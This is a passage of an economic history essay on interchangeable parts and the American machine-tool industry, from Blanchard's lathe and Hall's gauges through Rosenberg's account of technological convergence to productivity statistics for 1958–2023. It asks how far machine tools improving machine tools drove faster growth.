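The wooden stock of a musket has no straight lines or true circles, so an ordinary lathe can't shape it. Around 1819 Thomas Blanchard, a Massachusetts inventor who had studied descriptions of the Portsmouth machines, built a lathe that could. An iron model of the stock and a wooden blank turn slowly side by side. A wheel rolls over the model, and a linkage moves a spinning cutter along the same path over the blank. The lathe shaped a stock in about nine minutes.

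The cutter copies the model at full size, so any error in the model appears at the same size in the wood. This accuracy was good enough for a gunstock, and an iron model wears slowly.

Cutting the recesses for the barrel and the lock was harder than shaping the outside of the stock, because the recesses had to fit metal parts. The federal armory at Springfield, Massachusetts, took Blanchard on as a contractor and gave him materials, power and an income while he worked on the problem. By 1826 he had a line of 14 machines, each performing a different operation, and 17 men did work that had taken 75. These figures come from Brand's *Digression 1*, a short history of precision manufacture that draws mainly on the historian David Hounshell.

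Trebat (2025) reports in *Money, the market, and the military origins of the American System* that British officials who toured American factories in the 1850s were so impressed that they ordered the gun-stocking machinery without comparing other uses for the money. The government's rifle factory at Enfield used one of the lathes for a century.

### Hall's rifle works and the armories

Metal parts were harder to make interchangeable. John Hall, a gunmaker from Maine, had designed a rifle that loaded at the rear of the barrel, and in 1819 the War Department ordered 1,000 of them. It also paid him to work out how to make them at the Harpers Ferry armory in Virginia. A gunlock works if its parts are accurate to within about a fifth of a millimetre, but Brand quotes an estimate that Hall's parts had to be accurate to within a fiftieth of a millimetre, or 20 micrometres, to interchange.

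Hall relied on three sets of 63 gauges, one for the men and boys who cut the parts, one for the inspectors and one kept as a master. The first two sets slowly lost accuracy as parts rubbed against them. When they disagreed, Hall's staff checked both against the master set, which wore very little because it was seldom used for anything else. Hall also built his machines entirely of metal when most shops still used wooden frames, and he positioned parts for cutting using fixed reference points, called bearing points.

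Most of the operators were boys of twelve to fifteen. The machines stopped by themselves at the end of a cut, so one boy could look after three or four. Hall claimed that a boy with his machines did more work than ten men with files. He paid the boys 35 cents a day and his skilled men $1.75, so ten men cost $17.50, fifty times as much as one boy. But Hall employed as many mechanics on the machines as operators. Including a mechanic's wage raises the cost to $2.10, about an eighth of the cost of filing. That is still a large saving, before counting the price of the machines and gauges, but most of the wage bill now went to the mechanics.

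The head of the armory disliked Hall's methods and prompted a Congressional investigation in 1826. Three examiners spent three weeks in the works and reported that they would not have believed the machines' precision without seeing it. They thought the system was expensive to set up but cheap to run in large quantities. But the armories made only about 20,000 of Hall's rifles in all, and Trebat notes in *Technological Advance and the “Military-Industrial Complex” in Early America* that the fixed cost of machines and gauges kept the cost of each rifle high.

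Springfield made standard muskets in much greater numbers. It had divided the work into small tasks and introduced gauges before 1815, and it adopted new machines as contractors developed them. In 1840 Springfield and Harpers Ferry together made 23,000 firearms. Gunmakers who wanted federal contracts had to let both armories use their inventions without royalties, and the armories encouraged visitors to copy drawings and study machines. In France, by contrast, the armory at Saint-Étienne bound workers with very long contracts and kept each man from learning the whole process.

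In 1852, a flood at Harpers Ferry soaked 9,000 muskets, giving the armories an unplanned test of interchangeable parts. According to Brand, workers took all the muskets apart, cleaned the pieces and put them back together at random, and every musket worked.

### The Eli Whitney legend

Many schoolbooks credit Eli Whitney, the inventor of a machine for cleaning cotton, with inventing interchangeable parts. In 1798 Whitney, who knew little about guns, contracted to supply the government with 10,000 muskets in two years. He delivered the first 500 in 1801 and the last in 1809. In the meantime he gave a famous demonstration for John Adams and Thomas Jefferson, assembling locks from parts that he seemed to pick at random.

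According to the Linda Hall Library, Whitney claimed in the 1820s to have invented interchangeable parts. His first biographer, Denison Olmsted, printed the claim in 1832 and again in 1846, and reputable historians repeated it until 1960. That year Robert Woodbury, a historian at MIT, published *The Legend of Eli Whitney and Interchangeable Parts*, which reported that parts from surviving Whitney muskets did not interchange. American Heritage's *Eli Whitney's Other Talent* calls Woodbury's article the most important of those that re-examined Whitney's record.

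According to the presenter of BackStory's history broadcast *Fake It Until You Make It*, Merritt Roe Smith, the leading historian of the armories, thinks Whitney "pretty much faked" the demonstration. Smith himself says on the programme that Whitney never achieved interchangeability and that others achieved it over about forty years, but that Whitney still deserves credit for promoting the idea.

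Simeon North of Connecticut has a better claim to a place in the story. Invention & Technology's *Robbins & Lawrence And The American System* (1991) credits him with the first contract for guns with interchangeable parts, an 1813 order for 20,000 pistols in which any part of one had to fit all the others. While working on it, North or one of his employees very probably built the first milling machine, which historians had also credited to Whitney.

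Interchangeability developed much more slowly than the legend suggests, and the difference has some bearing on the growth question. The legend, in which one inventor had solved the problem by 1801, makes interchangeability look like a sudden advance that spread quickly because it was profitable.

### Forty years of public money

Smith says that the armories spent more than two million dollars on uniform parts over forty years, and that only the federal government could have afforded it. Army officers had seen huge numbers of damaged weapons go to waste in the War of 1812. They wanted guns that soldiers could repair in the field, and were willing to pay almost any price for them. They did not expect large savings. Hounshell (1985) concluded in the standard history, *From the American system to mass production, 1800-1932*, that the War Department would have settled for hand labour if hand labour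 could have done the job.

Trebat finds no evidence that the new methods lowered costs even by the middle of the century. In 1840 nearly all the private gunmakers who seem to have been able to use them were working for the army. Of six large private factories he could identify, the four with federal contracts survived. The other two, including Samuel Colt's first company, went out of business in 1842 and came back when they won army contracts.

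Many economic historians have explained American mass production by high wages and cheap raw materials, which encouraged manufacturers to replace workers with machines. Trebat replies that these conditions affected every industry, yet almost all the basic machines came from a single industry between 1810 and 1840. He also cites estimates that British industry used more machinery per worker than American industry in 1860. His argument is strong on where the methods came from but weaker on why they later spread, because a manufacturer could copy a machine that the army had paid to develop and use it to save on wages.

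At 6% interest, an investor who waits forty years for a return has to get back more than ten dollars for each dollar spent. Few private investors would have accepted those terms for a method that prominent engineers thought impossible. Whitworth, whose gauges had done much for accurate work, doubted in the 1850s that machines could ever make interchangeable parts without skilled hands.

### Machines without interchangeable parts

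For decades, most private manufacturers bought the armories' machines but still employed fitters. Colt's second company had about 400 specialised machine tools at Hartford, and Colt claimed publicly that his revolvers had interchangeable parts. In London in 1851 he mixed up the parts of ten revolvers and reassembled them, but he had prepared those guns specially. Hounshell found that the ordinary Colt revolver "did not come close to being interchangeable". Writers still disagree. Hintz, writing for the National Museum of American History, lists Colt among the first to achieve interchangeable parts on a mass scale, citing the factory's jigs, bearing points and gauges. But that equipment doesn't prove the parts were interchangeable, because a factory can use it to get parts nearly to size and then finish them by hand with files.

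Sewing-machine makers split over the same choice. Wheeler & Wilson hired a mechanic from Colt's factory, refined the methods until its parts were interchangeable, and made 25,000 machines in 1860. Singer, which built its machines largely by hand, made about half as many. In 1870 Singer contracted production out to a firm that used armory methods, but it soon ended the arrangement, calling the work sloppy and insisting that a good sewing machine needed hand filing. Singer still overtook Wheeler & Wilson through advertising, hire purchase and sales offices abroad.

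Hounshell examined surviving Singer machines as well as the company's records. According to Trebat's summary of his book, the parts still did not interchange in the early 1880s, although the company was by then changing its methods. Brand, relying on the same book, says Singer was making a million machines a year in 1886, still without interchangeable parts. On either account, one of the world's largest machinery manufacturers still lacked interchangeable parts three decades after its founding and about sixty years after Hall's first order. It adopted them when it had to supply large numbers of machines and spare parts to many distant places.

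Singer's history also shows that a factory can expand greatly while fitters finish every product by hand. But such a factory has to hire and train more fitters as output grows, which is the limit on machine-building that Marx described. Interchangeable parts relax that limit only when a factory adopts them fully.

### Inside the machine-tool works

Machine-tool builders had the equipment for interchangeable work before almost anyone else, and some of them used it on their own products. Brown & Sharpe of Rhode Island made sewing machines under contract and developed several new machine tools to do so. Thomson (2010) found in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* that the company used its own inventions to make machine tools as well as sewing machines. These inventions included an automatic lathe for screws and a universal milling machine from the 1860s, and a grinder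 from the 1870s. Other machine-tool builders also bought the grinder.

Ludwig Loewe of Berlin learned interchangeable methods in American workshops and founded a firm in 1870 to make sewing machines and firearms. Mazzoleni's *The Role of Sales Agents in the Diffusion of U.S. Machine Tool Technology* describes how the firm soon began making machine tools as well, building them to standard designs for stock rather than to each customer's order.

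By the 1870s, good builders could produce screws, gears, shafts and handles for their machines in batches, much as gunmakers produced lock parts. This did not mean that anyone could assemble a machine tool from a bin of parts. Still, building to a standard design saves drawings, patterns and set-up time, even if a fitter finishes every machine.

Low sales volume was one obstacle. Brown & Sharpe shipped an average of 54 machine tools a year in the 1860s, spread over several types. If the fixtures and gauges for one design cost $5,000 and saved $20 of fitting on each machine (both figures are invented), the builder would have to sell 250 machines to recover the cost. That would take more than four and a half years at 54 a year, even if every customer bought the same design, but less than four days at Wheeler & Wilson's rate of 25,000 a year. The case for fixtures improved as Brown & Sharpe's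 shipments grew to about 900 machines a year by the 1890s, but machine-tool builders never came close to their customers' volume.

Accuracy was the harder obstacle, at least for the parts that have to line up. On a lathe, the spindle that turns the work must be parallel to the slide that carries the tool. If it tilts sideways by 10 micrometres over 300 mm, a shaft of that length comes out 20 micrometres thicker at one end than at the other. Five joints lie between the spindle and the tool:

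- the spindle in its bearings
- the bearings in the headstock, the casting that holds them
- the headstock on the bed
- the carriage on the bed
- the cross-slide on the carriage

To keep the total tilt within 10 micrometres with parts picked at random, a builder would have to hold each of the five joints to 2 micrometres in the worst case. If the errors are independent and partly cancel, about 4.5 micrometres per joint (10 divided by the square root of 5) would usually be enough. Whitworth's best fitters could reach that accuracy on small parts, but nobody in the 1870s could routinely machine metre-long iron castings to it. Hall's limit for a gunlock was 20 micrometres on parts a few centimetres long, so armory methods were four to ten times too coarse for making the slides of the armories' own machine tools.

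A fitter can avoid the problem. He assembles the lathe from parts accurate to perhaps a tenth of a millimetre, measures how far the spindle tilts, and scrapes the underside of the headstock until the tilt is gone. That one correction cancels the combined errors of all five joints, so he never needs to know them separately. But the headstock now suits only that bed, and someone has to align it again if it is moved to another lathe of the same model.

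Machine tools remain hard to build from interchangeable parts even as machining improves, because a machine tool has to be more accurate than the parts it cuts. Once better lathes and planers could hold a tolerance of 5 micrometres on a casting, customers wanted machines that could hold 5 micrometres on their own products, and the joints of those machines had to be more accurate still. Interchangeable parts therefore came to sewing machines and bicycles well before they came to the slides of the machine tools that made them.

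Making machine tools with machine tools still required one manual step long after machines had taken over the rest of the work. A skilled worker had to scrape the slides of each new lathe and align its spindle, so a builder who doubled output needed about twice as many such workers. Precision grinding later replaced part of this work, and many modern machine tools run on rolling guides that specialist factories grind to size and sell by the metre. Builders can bolt these on with little fitting.

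## How customers' problems improved machine tools

In the mid-nineteenth century, some workshops gave up general engineering to make machine tools for sale. The factories that now grind guides for other builders' machines are a late case of this division of labour. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, by the economist Nathan Rosenberg (1963), is still the usual account of how it helped the tools improve. Rosenberg started from a finding of the 1950s that better technology had raised American incomes per head far more than extra workers and machines had. Economists had said little about where that technology came from, and he traced some of it to factories that bought machine tools but could not make some component quickly or accurately enough.

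### Different products, the same cuts

Rifles, sewing machines and bicycles have different uses, but their makers built all three from metal parts and shaped nearly all of those parts with the same few operations: turning, boring, drilling, milling, planing and grinding. The machines that perform these operations must all carry power to the cutter, feed the work at a steady rate, resist vibration and keep the cutting edge from overheating. Rosenberg used the term technological convergence for the way industries with unrelated products come to depend on the same technical knowledge.

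Factories sometimes moved from one of these products to the next. In 1878 Albert Pope made his first Columbia bicycles in a corner of the Weed Sewing Machine Company's plant in Hartford. A sewing-machine company in Coventry, England, had begun making bicycles about ten years earlier. By 1905 many American firms that had made only bicycles in 1900 were mainly making cars.

Convergence created a market for firms that sold machine tools to all these industries, but these firms took time to appear. Until about 1840 American machine shops built almost anything, mostly for nearby customers because machinery was expensive to transport. In 1852 the Philadelphia locomotive builder Matthias Baldwin still advertised all kinds of machinery to order. British visitors explained that shops made such a range because demand for a single product was often too small to keep a large works busy. Railways then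 cut the cost of freight, so a shop could sell one type of machine across the country. Thomson estimates that American machine-tool firms employed about 100 people in 1850, 1,000 in 1860 and 29,000 in 1900, though the early figures come from a different kind of record.

A specialist machine-tool firm can solve a problem for one customer, then sell the solution to others and spread the design cost among them. Suppose a better feed mechanism costs $10,000 to design and saves each factory that uses it $4,000 (both figures are invented). No single factory would pay for the design, but a firm with ten customers could charge each an extra $2,000 and make $10,000 after covering the design cost.

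On this account, the machine-tool loop is longer than lathes making lathes because it runs through customers. A customer's difficulty leads to a better machine, other customers use it to make new products, and those products bring new difficulties. Machine-tool makers are customers too, so they benefit directly from some of the improvements. The pattern also appeared in Britain where, according to the historian Roderick Floud, the growth of bicycles, typewriters, sewing machines, electrical goods and cars meant that machine-tool firms had to change their products constantly.

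### From rifles and sewing machines to crankshafts

The universal milling machine began with a problem in an armory. During the Civil War, Frederick Howe ran a factory in Providence, Rhode Island, that made rifles for the government. His workers were making twist drills, which have spiral grooves, by hand, and he asked Joseph Brown of Brown & Sharpe to mechanise the job. Brown's machine cut the spiral by turning the drill slowly while feeding it past the cutter. The same motions suited gears and many other awkward shapes. Howe's company received the first machine in 1862. By the mid-1860s, two of the largest machine-tool builders, William Sellers and William Bement of Philadelphia, had also bought universal milling machines, so within about four years the solution to a rifle-maker's problem had improved the equipment of machine-tool makers.

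The precision grinder solved a problem in making sewing machines. Their fast-moving parts had to be hardened to resist wear, but hardening distorted the steel slightly. The cutters of the time could barely cut hardened steel to correct this, though an abrasive wheel could. In the mid-1870s Henry Leland, who ran Brown & Sharpe's sewing-machine department, persuaded Brown that a machine for grinding straight and tapered parts would sell widely. Brown designed it, and Leland made it heavier and more rigid.

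Bicycles created the next demand because they run on ball bearings. The balls must be almost perfectly round and identical in size, the rings they roll in must be equally accurate, and both must be hard. The historian Robert Woodbury, whom Rosenberg quotes, concluded that only grinding could meet those requirements.

Car makers, whose engines and gears used strong alloy steels, wanted grinders for heavier work, and artificial abrasives had by then made grinding wheels much better at removing metal. Charles Norton, who had developed Brown & Sharpe's grinders, left to build larger ones, at first in a Detroit partnership with Leland, who later became president of Cadillac. Norton's crankshaft grinder reportedly did in 15 minutes what had taken skilled men five hours by hand. Grinders had started out finishing parts already shaped on a lathe, but they came to do much of the shaping as well.

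### Fixing one part exposes another

Rosenberg's later paper *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969) argues that engineers worked on particular problems and not others because the weakest part of a complex machine is easy to see. When one operation speeds up, the next one visibly holds up the work. The wish to save money can't explain why a firm looks in one place first, since every firm wants lower costs.

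In the early 1890s, bicycle makers began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a forming tool, a cutter whose edge has the profile of the finished part. The drill working on the inside couldn't keep up. Suppose, with invented times, that shaping took six minutes and drilling took five, with both done at once. Reducing the shaping to two minutes would shorten the job only from six minutes to five. To speed up the drilling, the makers adopted the oil-tube drill, which carries oil through a channel to its point to cool the edge and wash out the chips. Gunmakers had already used such drills for rifle barrels.

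A larger case began in 1900 at the Paris Exposition, where Frederick Taylor and his colleagues from Bethlehem Steel showed cutting tools made of a new alloy, high-speed steel. Older tool steel softened above about 180°C, but the new steel stayed hard to about 590°C. It took heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous limit of 18 to 22. Existing lathes could neither run that fast nor withstand the force. Builders responded with heavier beds, stronger feeds and wider belts. They also fitted gears, which the operator changed with a lever, in place of the stepped pulleys that had set the speed. The gears improved the lathes well beyond what the new steel required.

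The Cincinnati Milling Machine Company found that the cutters on its milling machines failed long before the machines reached full power. A redesigned cutter removed 50% more metal per horsepower.

These cases bear on the argument that self-improving systems slow down because improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. Bottlenecks did hold back machine tools, since high-speed steel was of little use on an old lathe, but they also made it clear to engineers exactly what to fix next. How much a bottleneck slows a system therefore depends on how long people take to widen it, which here was a few years. Rosenberg's examples may make this look easier than it was, because he chose cases in which somebody found the solution. He admitted that historical examples prove nothing by themselves.

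### Who did the inventing

In Rosenberg's account, problems arose in customers' factories and machine-tool firms solved them. Thomson tested whether the solutions came from machine-tool firms, using 773 patents on metalworking lathes from 1836 to 1865 and from the first two years of each later decade, up to 1921. Where he could, he traced the firms in a position to use each patent. Some sold machine tools, and the others used their lathes to make other products, such as screws, watches or harvesters.

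| Period | Share of traced lathe patents held by machine-tool firms |
|---|---|
| 1846–65 | 26% |
| 1870–81 | 46% |
| 1890–1901 | 66% |
| 1910–21 | 69% |

Early on, customers mostly solved their own problems, and specialists took over as they became more common. Even after 1910, nearly a third of the traced patents belonged to firms that didn't sell machine tools. The figures probably understate the customers' part in the early years, because the first milling machines and turret lathes (lathes with several tools on a revolving holder) went unpatented, and the Springfield Armory invented a great deal but patented little. Taylor's steel and the electric motor attached to each machine, two of the most important later changes, also came from outside the industry. General Electric applied such motors to milling machines in 1901 and to grinders in 1904.

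Thomson's figures also allow a rough check on whether better tools made inventors more productive. Lathe patents rose roughly tenfold, from about 9 a year in 1856–65 to about 92 a year in 1920–21, while the number of workers in the machinery industry rose about fourteenfold. Patents vary too much in value for this comparison to be conclusive, but it provides no evidence that invention grew faster than the workforce.

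Those people carried the knowledge from firm to firm. Thomson identified 106 prominent workers from Brown & Sharpe's history, and almost 70% of them left for other companies or founded their own. They went to at least 91 firms, including machine-tool makers in Cincinnati and Cleveland and the car makers Cadillac and Packard. They received 872 patents after joining Brown & Sharpe, and the company used only a fifth of them. Brown & Sharpe complained about losing staff, but in 1902 it sold 91 machines to firms its former workers had joined.

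People who had never worked for the maker also learned from its machines. An English observer wrote in 1900 that American catalogues contained enough detail for any builder to make the machine. A Danish firm built a Brown & Sharpe milling machine this way and copied the description word for word in its advertising. The historian Ralf Richter describes American and German builders as one interdependent community that exchanged technology on an extraordinary scale. When an advantage spreads this quickly, it tends to speed up the industry as a whole and to stop any one firm from dominating it.

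### How much the loop fed itself

Rosenberg describes how improvements spread, but not how many machine tools were used to make other machine tools. The best evidence on that is in McDougall's *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910* (1966). McDougall approached 21 machine-tool companies with roots in the nineteenth century, and all but a few had lost or destroyed their early records. Brown & Sharpe, however, had kept a list of all 23,658 machines it shipped from September 1861 to June 1905, with the type, date and price of each and usually the buyer.

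| Buyers of Brown & Sharpe machines | 1870–74 | 1885–89 | 1895–99 | 1900–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-tool makers | 16 | 90 | 439 | 649 |
| Sewing and shoe machine makers | 135 | 88 | 140 | 253 |
| Government arsenals | 14 | 379 | 409 | 601 |
| Electrical equipment makers | 0 | 49 | 538 | 797 |
| Calculator and cash register makers | 0 | 13 | 183 | 716 |
| Bicycle makers | 0 | 27 | 267 | 78 |
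| Car makers | 0 | 0 | 55 | 268 |

The rows follow Rosenberg's sequence closely, but the match is not fully independent confirmation, because McDougall had lent Rosenberg the Brown & Sharpe data before either published.

The top row adds up to 1,497 machines sold to other machine-tool makers from 1861 to 1904. Brown & Sharpe had shipped 22,478 machines by the end of 1904, and McDougall could assign 13,979 of them to a buyer's industry, so machine-tool makers bought 10.7% of the machines with known buyers. This share ranged from roughly 5% to 15% across five-year periods, and was about as high in the 1860s as after 1900. The Bullard Company of Connecticut, which made larger lathes and boring mills, sold 480 machines to machine-tool makers, about 13% of those with known buyers. McDougall's breakdown by industry stops a year before his total does, and adjusting for this raises Bullard's share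 to about 14%.

The figure of a tenth is rough. More than a third of Brown & Sharpe's machines went to agents or to buyers McDougall couldn't place, and if none of those reached a machine-tool maker, the share would fall to 6.7%. Thomson's separate survey of most of the company's 1902 shipments found that 118 machines, about 8% of domestic sales, went to 41 American machine-tool firms. The share could also be too low, because the records leave out the machines Brown & Sharpe built and kept, and it used its own designs to make machine tools. The count also treats a small grinder and a large milling machine as equal. Finally, the figure comes from only two firms. Brown & Sharpe made less than 3% of the country's machine tools in 1900, and McDougall looked for records of the early Philadelphia companies but couldn't find any.

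Even with these doubts, the one-tenth figure is a useful estimate of the self-use share, the fraction of the cost of making machine tools that is spent on machine tools. An industry that sells a tenth of its output, by value, to itself also spends about a tenth of its revenue on its own products. The rest goes on wages, iron, steel, buildings, interest and profit. A 20% fall in the price of machine tools would therefore cut the cost of making the next ones by only about 2%.

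A tenth is still a high share for an industry to sell to itself. Thomson attributes this to the variety of machines a shop needs. Few builders made every type, so a lathe maker bought its milling machines and grinders from competitors.

### A small industry that came late

McDougall was most struck by how few machines there were. Brown & Sharpe took until 1875 to ship its first thousand, and it shipped more than half of its 23,658 machines after the start of 1899. Its sewing machines brought in more money than its machine tools until 1885, and machine tools first made up more than half of its sales in 1898. Just over half of the machines Bullard shipped up to 1910 went out in the last ten years of that period. McDougall concluded that light metal-cutting machine tools mattered little in quantity while the United States was first industrialising. They became important when factories began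 making bicycles, cash registers and electrical equipment in large numbers.

He thought it unlikely that a technical advance inside Brown & Sharpe explained the late surge, because the company's products, which were also inputs to its own production, showed "no apparent marked technical change over time". He based this on the range of machines the firm sold and did not measure their performance. The company's patents suggest that the machines did improve in their details. It received 5 in the 1860s, 5 in the 1870s, 21 in the 1880s and 56 in the 1890s, for things like steadier cutting, quicker setting up and finer adjustment. A milling machine of 1900 could have the same name in the catalogue as one of 1865 and be a much better machine. W. Paul Strassmann, who commented on the paper, asked whether the accounts could show how prices had changed compared with cutting speed and capacity, which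 is the comparison needed to test the claim.

Strassmann also warned that McDougall's shipment figures might give the wrong growth rate. McDougall left out machines built for one special job, which probably spread later and partly replaced standard ones, so his figures may understate later growth. He also left out the lathes and planers that workshops copied or built for themselves. These were probably more common early on, so leaving them out makes early output look smaller and growth look faster. Nobody knows which of these opposite errors is larger.

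Roe held that modern machinery could not be built without machine tools, and Rosenberg argued that a responsive machinery industry "has been the key to successful industrialization". McDougall's figures, which show that the machine tool industry developed late and was small, are compatible with these views up to a point. An industry can be essential without selling much, since a single milling machine can cut parts for thousands of sewing machines a year and last for decades. The number of machines sold measures the industry's size but is a poor guide to what its customers would have done without it.

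The timing of the industry's growth is harder to reconcile with a loop that drives itself. About nine in ten of the machines with known buyers went to other industries, and shipments rose sharply only when those industries needed them. If machine-tool makers had been each other's main customers, growth in their output could have fed on itself from the start. Instead, for most of the nineteenth century, output grew about as fast as customers' demand.

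### The same account applied to computing

In *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry*, the economist Timothy Bresnahan (2019) asked how well Rosenberg's account fits information and communications technology. The account fits where the main customer is a technologist. A chip designer who buys design software can state the problem in technical terms, as a bicycle maker could say how round a steel ball had to be. The supplier's solution also suits other engineers with the same problem. Knowledge builds up among competing suppliers, much as it did among machine-tool firms.

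This pattern fails for commercial uses of computers, which Bresnahan says have produced most of the value of computing. A shop that puts its stock records on a computer also has to decide what to order differently, who will do it and how to run the warehouse. The software supplier doesn't know the shop's business, and the shop can't specify the software it needs until it has worked out how it will operate. An improvement that works in one shop may be of little use to a hospital or a bank. Bresnahan finds that the difficulty of combining technical knowledge with knowledge of the customer's business changes where knowledge builds up, how the supplying industry is organised and how widely firms share technical advances. Machine-tool makers had an easier job than most sellers of general-purpose tools, because their customers already knew what they wanted to make and could draw it.

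## How fast machine tools improved and their output grew

Customers who could say exactly what they needed gave machine-tool makers plenty to improve, but the pace of improvement depends on what one measures. A lathe may cut ten times faster than its predecessor but take nearly as many hours of work to build, and its maker may sell no more lathes than before.

### The time to cut a shaft

Cutting speed is the speed at which the metal passes the edge of the tool. In the example in Chest of Books' *Cutting Speed*, a page from an old machinists' textbook, a lathe turns a wrought-iron shaft 6 feet long and 4 inches thick (1.8 m by 10 cm). The time for one cut along a shaft is

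time = π × D × L / (12 × V × f)

where D is the diameter and L the length in inches, V is the cutting speed in feet per minute, and f is the feed, the distance in inches that the tool advances on each turn. At 25 feet a minute and a feed of 1/32 inch, the cut takes 96 minutes.

The tool usually limits cutting speed, because a faster cut heats the edge and wears it out sooner. Frederick Taylor, one of the developers of high-speed steel, expressed this as V × T^n = C, where V is the cutting speed, T is how long the edge lasts, and n and C depend mainly on the tool and the metal. For high-speed steel n is about 1/8, so running the lathe 9% faster halves the life of the edge. A new tool material raises C, and the permitted speed jumps. Digges's *Cutting Tests with Cemented Tungsten Carbide Lathe Tools* extended Taylor's relations to tungsten carbide, a much harder material that came into use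 at the end of the 1920s.

Duke and Brand, two economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, list typical speeds for successive materials in *Cyclical behavior of productivity in the machine tool industry* (1981). The table applies these speeds to the textbook's shaft. Its last row uses a speed and feed that *Machinery's Handbook*, the standard reference for machinists, gave in 2020 for an easily cut steel.

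| Tool material | Speed, feet per minute | Feed, inches per turn | Time for one cut, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel, until 1900 | 25 | 0.031 | 96 |
| High-speed steel, from 1900 | 90 | 0.031 | 27 |
| Tungsten carbide, from 1929 | 150 | 0.031 | 16 |
| Ceramic, by 1981 | 650 | 0.031 | 3.7 |
| Uncoated carbide, 2020 | 805 | 0.017 | 5.5 |

The ceramic row overstates how fast ceramics usually cut, since they are brittle and usually need a finer feed. The speed in the last row is 32 times that in the first, but the cut is only about 17 times quicker because the feed is finer.

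The time fell from 96 minutes to 5.5 in 120 years, an improvement of about 2.4% a year, which halves the time every 29 years. Accuracy improved about twice as fast, with errors halving roughly every 14 years. Based on the table's figures, cutting improved by 6.4% a year up to 1929 and by 1.2% a year from 1929 to 2020. The slowdown probably came later and was sharper, because 150 feet a minute is low for carbide. By the 1940s, British shops commonly milled steel with carbide cutters at up to 1,000 feet a minute, which is within the range the handbook gives for uncoated carbide today.

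Much of the later progress came from coatings, thin hard films that protect the edge. A timeline in Cutting Tool Engineering dates the first multilayer coatings to the 1970s. Assuming a coated edge runs 50% faster than the uncoated one in the table, the cut takes 3.7 minutes, and the rate of improvement since 1900 rises only to 2.8% a year.

### The rest of the job

A machinist also has to mount the shaft, set the tool, measure the work and take it off again. If this takes 30 minutes (an invented figure), the whole job would have taken 126 minutes in 1900 and would take 35.5 minutes with modern carbide. That makes the whole job about 3.5 times as fast, an improvement of 1.1% a year, compared with 17 times for cutting alone.

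Numerical control shortened the handling part of the job. A numerically controlled machine is guided by coded instructions, originally punched on paper tape, rather than by an operator turning wheels. Machine-tool makers began using it in their own factories in the mid-1950s. Duke and Brand cite a study of more than 350 companies in which it cut machining time by 35% to 50%. It also made possible the machining centre, which mills, drills and bores in one place and changes its own tools in seconds, a task that had taken an operator several minutes. Machining centres don't need many of the special fixtures that had made small batches expensive. If such a machine cut the 30 minutes of handling to 10, the job would take 15.5 minutes, one-eighth of the time it took in 1900, an improvement of 1.8% a year.

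These gains took a long time to reach most factories. In 1976–78, about twenty years after the first use of numerical control, only 2% of American machine tools had it. Even if each of those did twice the work of an ordinary machine, all the country's machine tools together would have done only 2% more work.

### Output per hour in the machine-tool industry

If better machine tools made it much easier to build machine tools, output per hour of work in the industry should have risen quickly. Duke and Brand measured output per hour for the years 1958 to 1980.

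| Average growth a year, 1958–80 | Output per hour | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Metal-cutting machine tools | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Metal-forming machine tools | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| All machine tools | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| All manufacturing | 2.8% | 3.8% |

Output per hour in the machine-tool industry grew less than half as fast as in manufacturing as a whole, and was lower in 1980 than in 1966. Makers of drills, cutters and measuring tools did only slightly better. York, in *Productivity trends in the machine tool accessories industry*, found that their output per hour grew 1.4% a year from 1963 to 1982, against 2.4% for manufacturing.

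Part of the weakness came from firms keeping skilled workers during slumps because they might not be able to hire them back. Between 1966 and 1971, for example, the industry's output fell by 48% but its hours of work fell by only 34%, so output per hour fell by 21%. Duke and Brand also point to small batches, which ruled out most of the mass-production methods that machine tools had made possible in other industries.

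The industry was also slow to buy its own products. It invested about half as much per worker in plant and equipment as the manufacturing average in 1977, and 40% of its machine tools were more than twenty years old, compared with 34% in metalworking generally. It was ahead in using numerical control, but still just under 4% of its machines had it.

The gap between cutting and forming machines is a small test of the loop. Factories build both kinds mainly with metal-cutting tools, so a better lathe helps a maker of presses about as much as a maker of lathes. If better cutting tools had been the main influence on productivity, both branches should have improved at similar rates. But productivity in metal-forming hardly improved, so other influences, such as the state of demand, were at least as strong.

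The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing* has figures for machine-tool makers from 1987 to 2023.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| 1987–97 | 1.9% |
| 1997–2002 | −4.9% |
| 2002–13 | 4.6% |
| 2013–23 | 0.2% |
| Whole period, 1987–2023 | 1.3% |

The shorter periods begin and end at turning points, which exaggerates the swings. The long-run growth rate of 1.3% a year is close to the 1.1% of 1958–80, and at that rate output per hour doubles in 54 years. In manufacturing as a whole, output per hour grew roughly 2% a year over the full period, with almost all of the growth before 2011.

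The Bureau of Labor Statistics also tracks machine shops, which use machine tools to make parts for other firms. Their output per hour rose only 0.5% a year between 1997 and 2022, although computer-controlled machines were common by then. The series goes back to 1987, but it drops by 16% in 1997, when the government changed its industrial classification, so comparisons across that year are doubtful.

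### Improvements that the statistics miss

Productivity figures count the value of the machines a factory ships, adjusted for price changes, so their accuracy depends on that adjustment. York describes how the Bureau makes it using price indexes. When a new model replaces an old one at a higher price, the Bureau's statisticians have to decide how much of the increase pays for a better machine. They usually value an improvement at what it costs the maker to add.

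Suppose a builder replaces a $100,000 lathe with one that sells for $130,000, costs $10,000 more to build and makes twice as many parts an hour. Statisticians count $10,000 of the price increase as improvement and the other $20,000 as inflation. Measured output per lathe rises by only 10%, although the new lathe makes 100% more parts an hour. If each lathe takes the same number of hours to build, the builder's measured labor productivity also rises by only 10%. The same method can overstate improvement when a builder adds expensive features that customers don't use.

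Some evidence suggests that the figures missed real improvement. The number of machine tools in use in the United States barely changed between 1963 and the late 1970s, yet the industries using them produced more. Duke and Brand think better machines also held back the output of machine tools, since a customer whose machines do more work needs fewer of them. To that extent, better quality slowed the loop's growth in quantity.

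A generous correction would add the whole 2.4% a year from the shaft example to the 1.3% for recent decades. This gives 3.7% a year, which is still ordinary steady growth, with a doubling time of 19 years. The true figure is almost certainly lower, because the makers of carbide tools are responsible for much of the increase in cutting speed and the official figures already include part of the gain.

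### Industrial output in ordinary years

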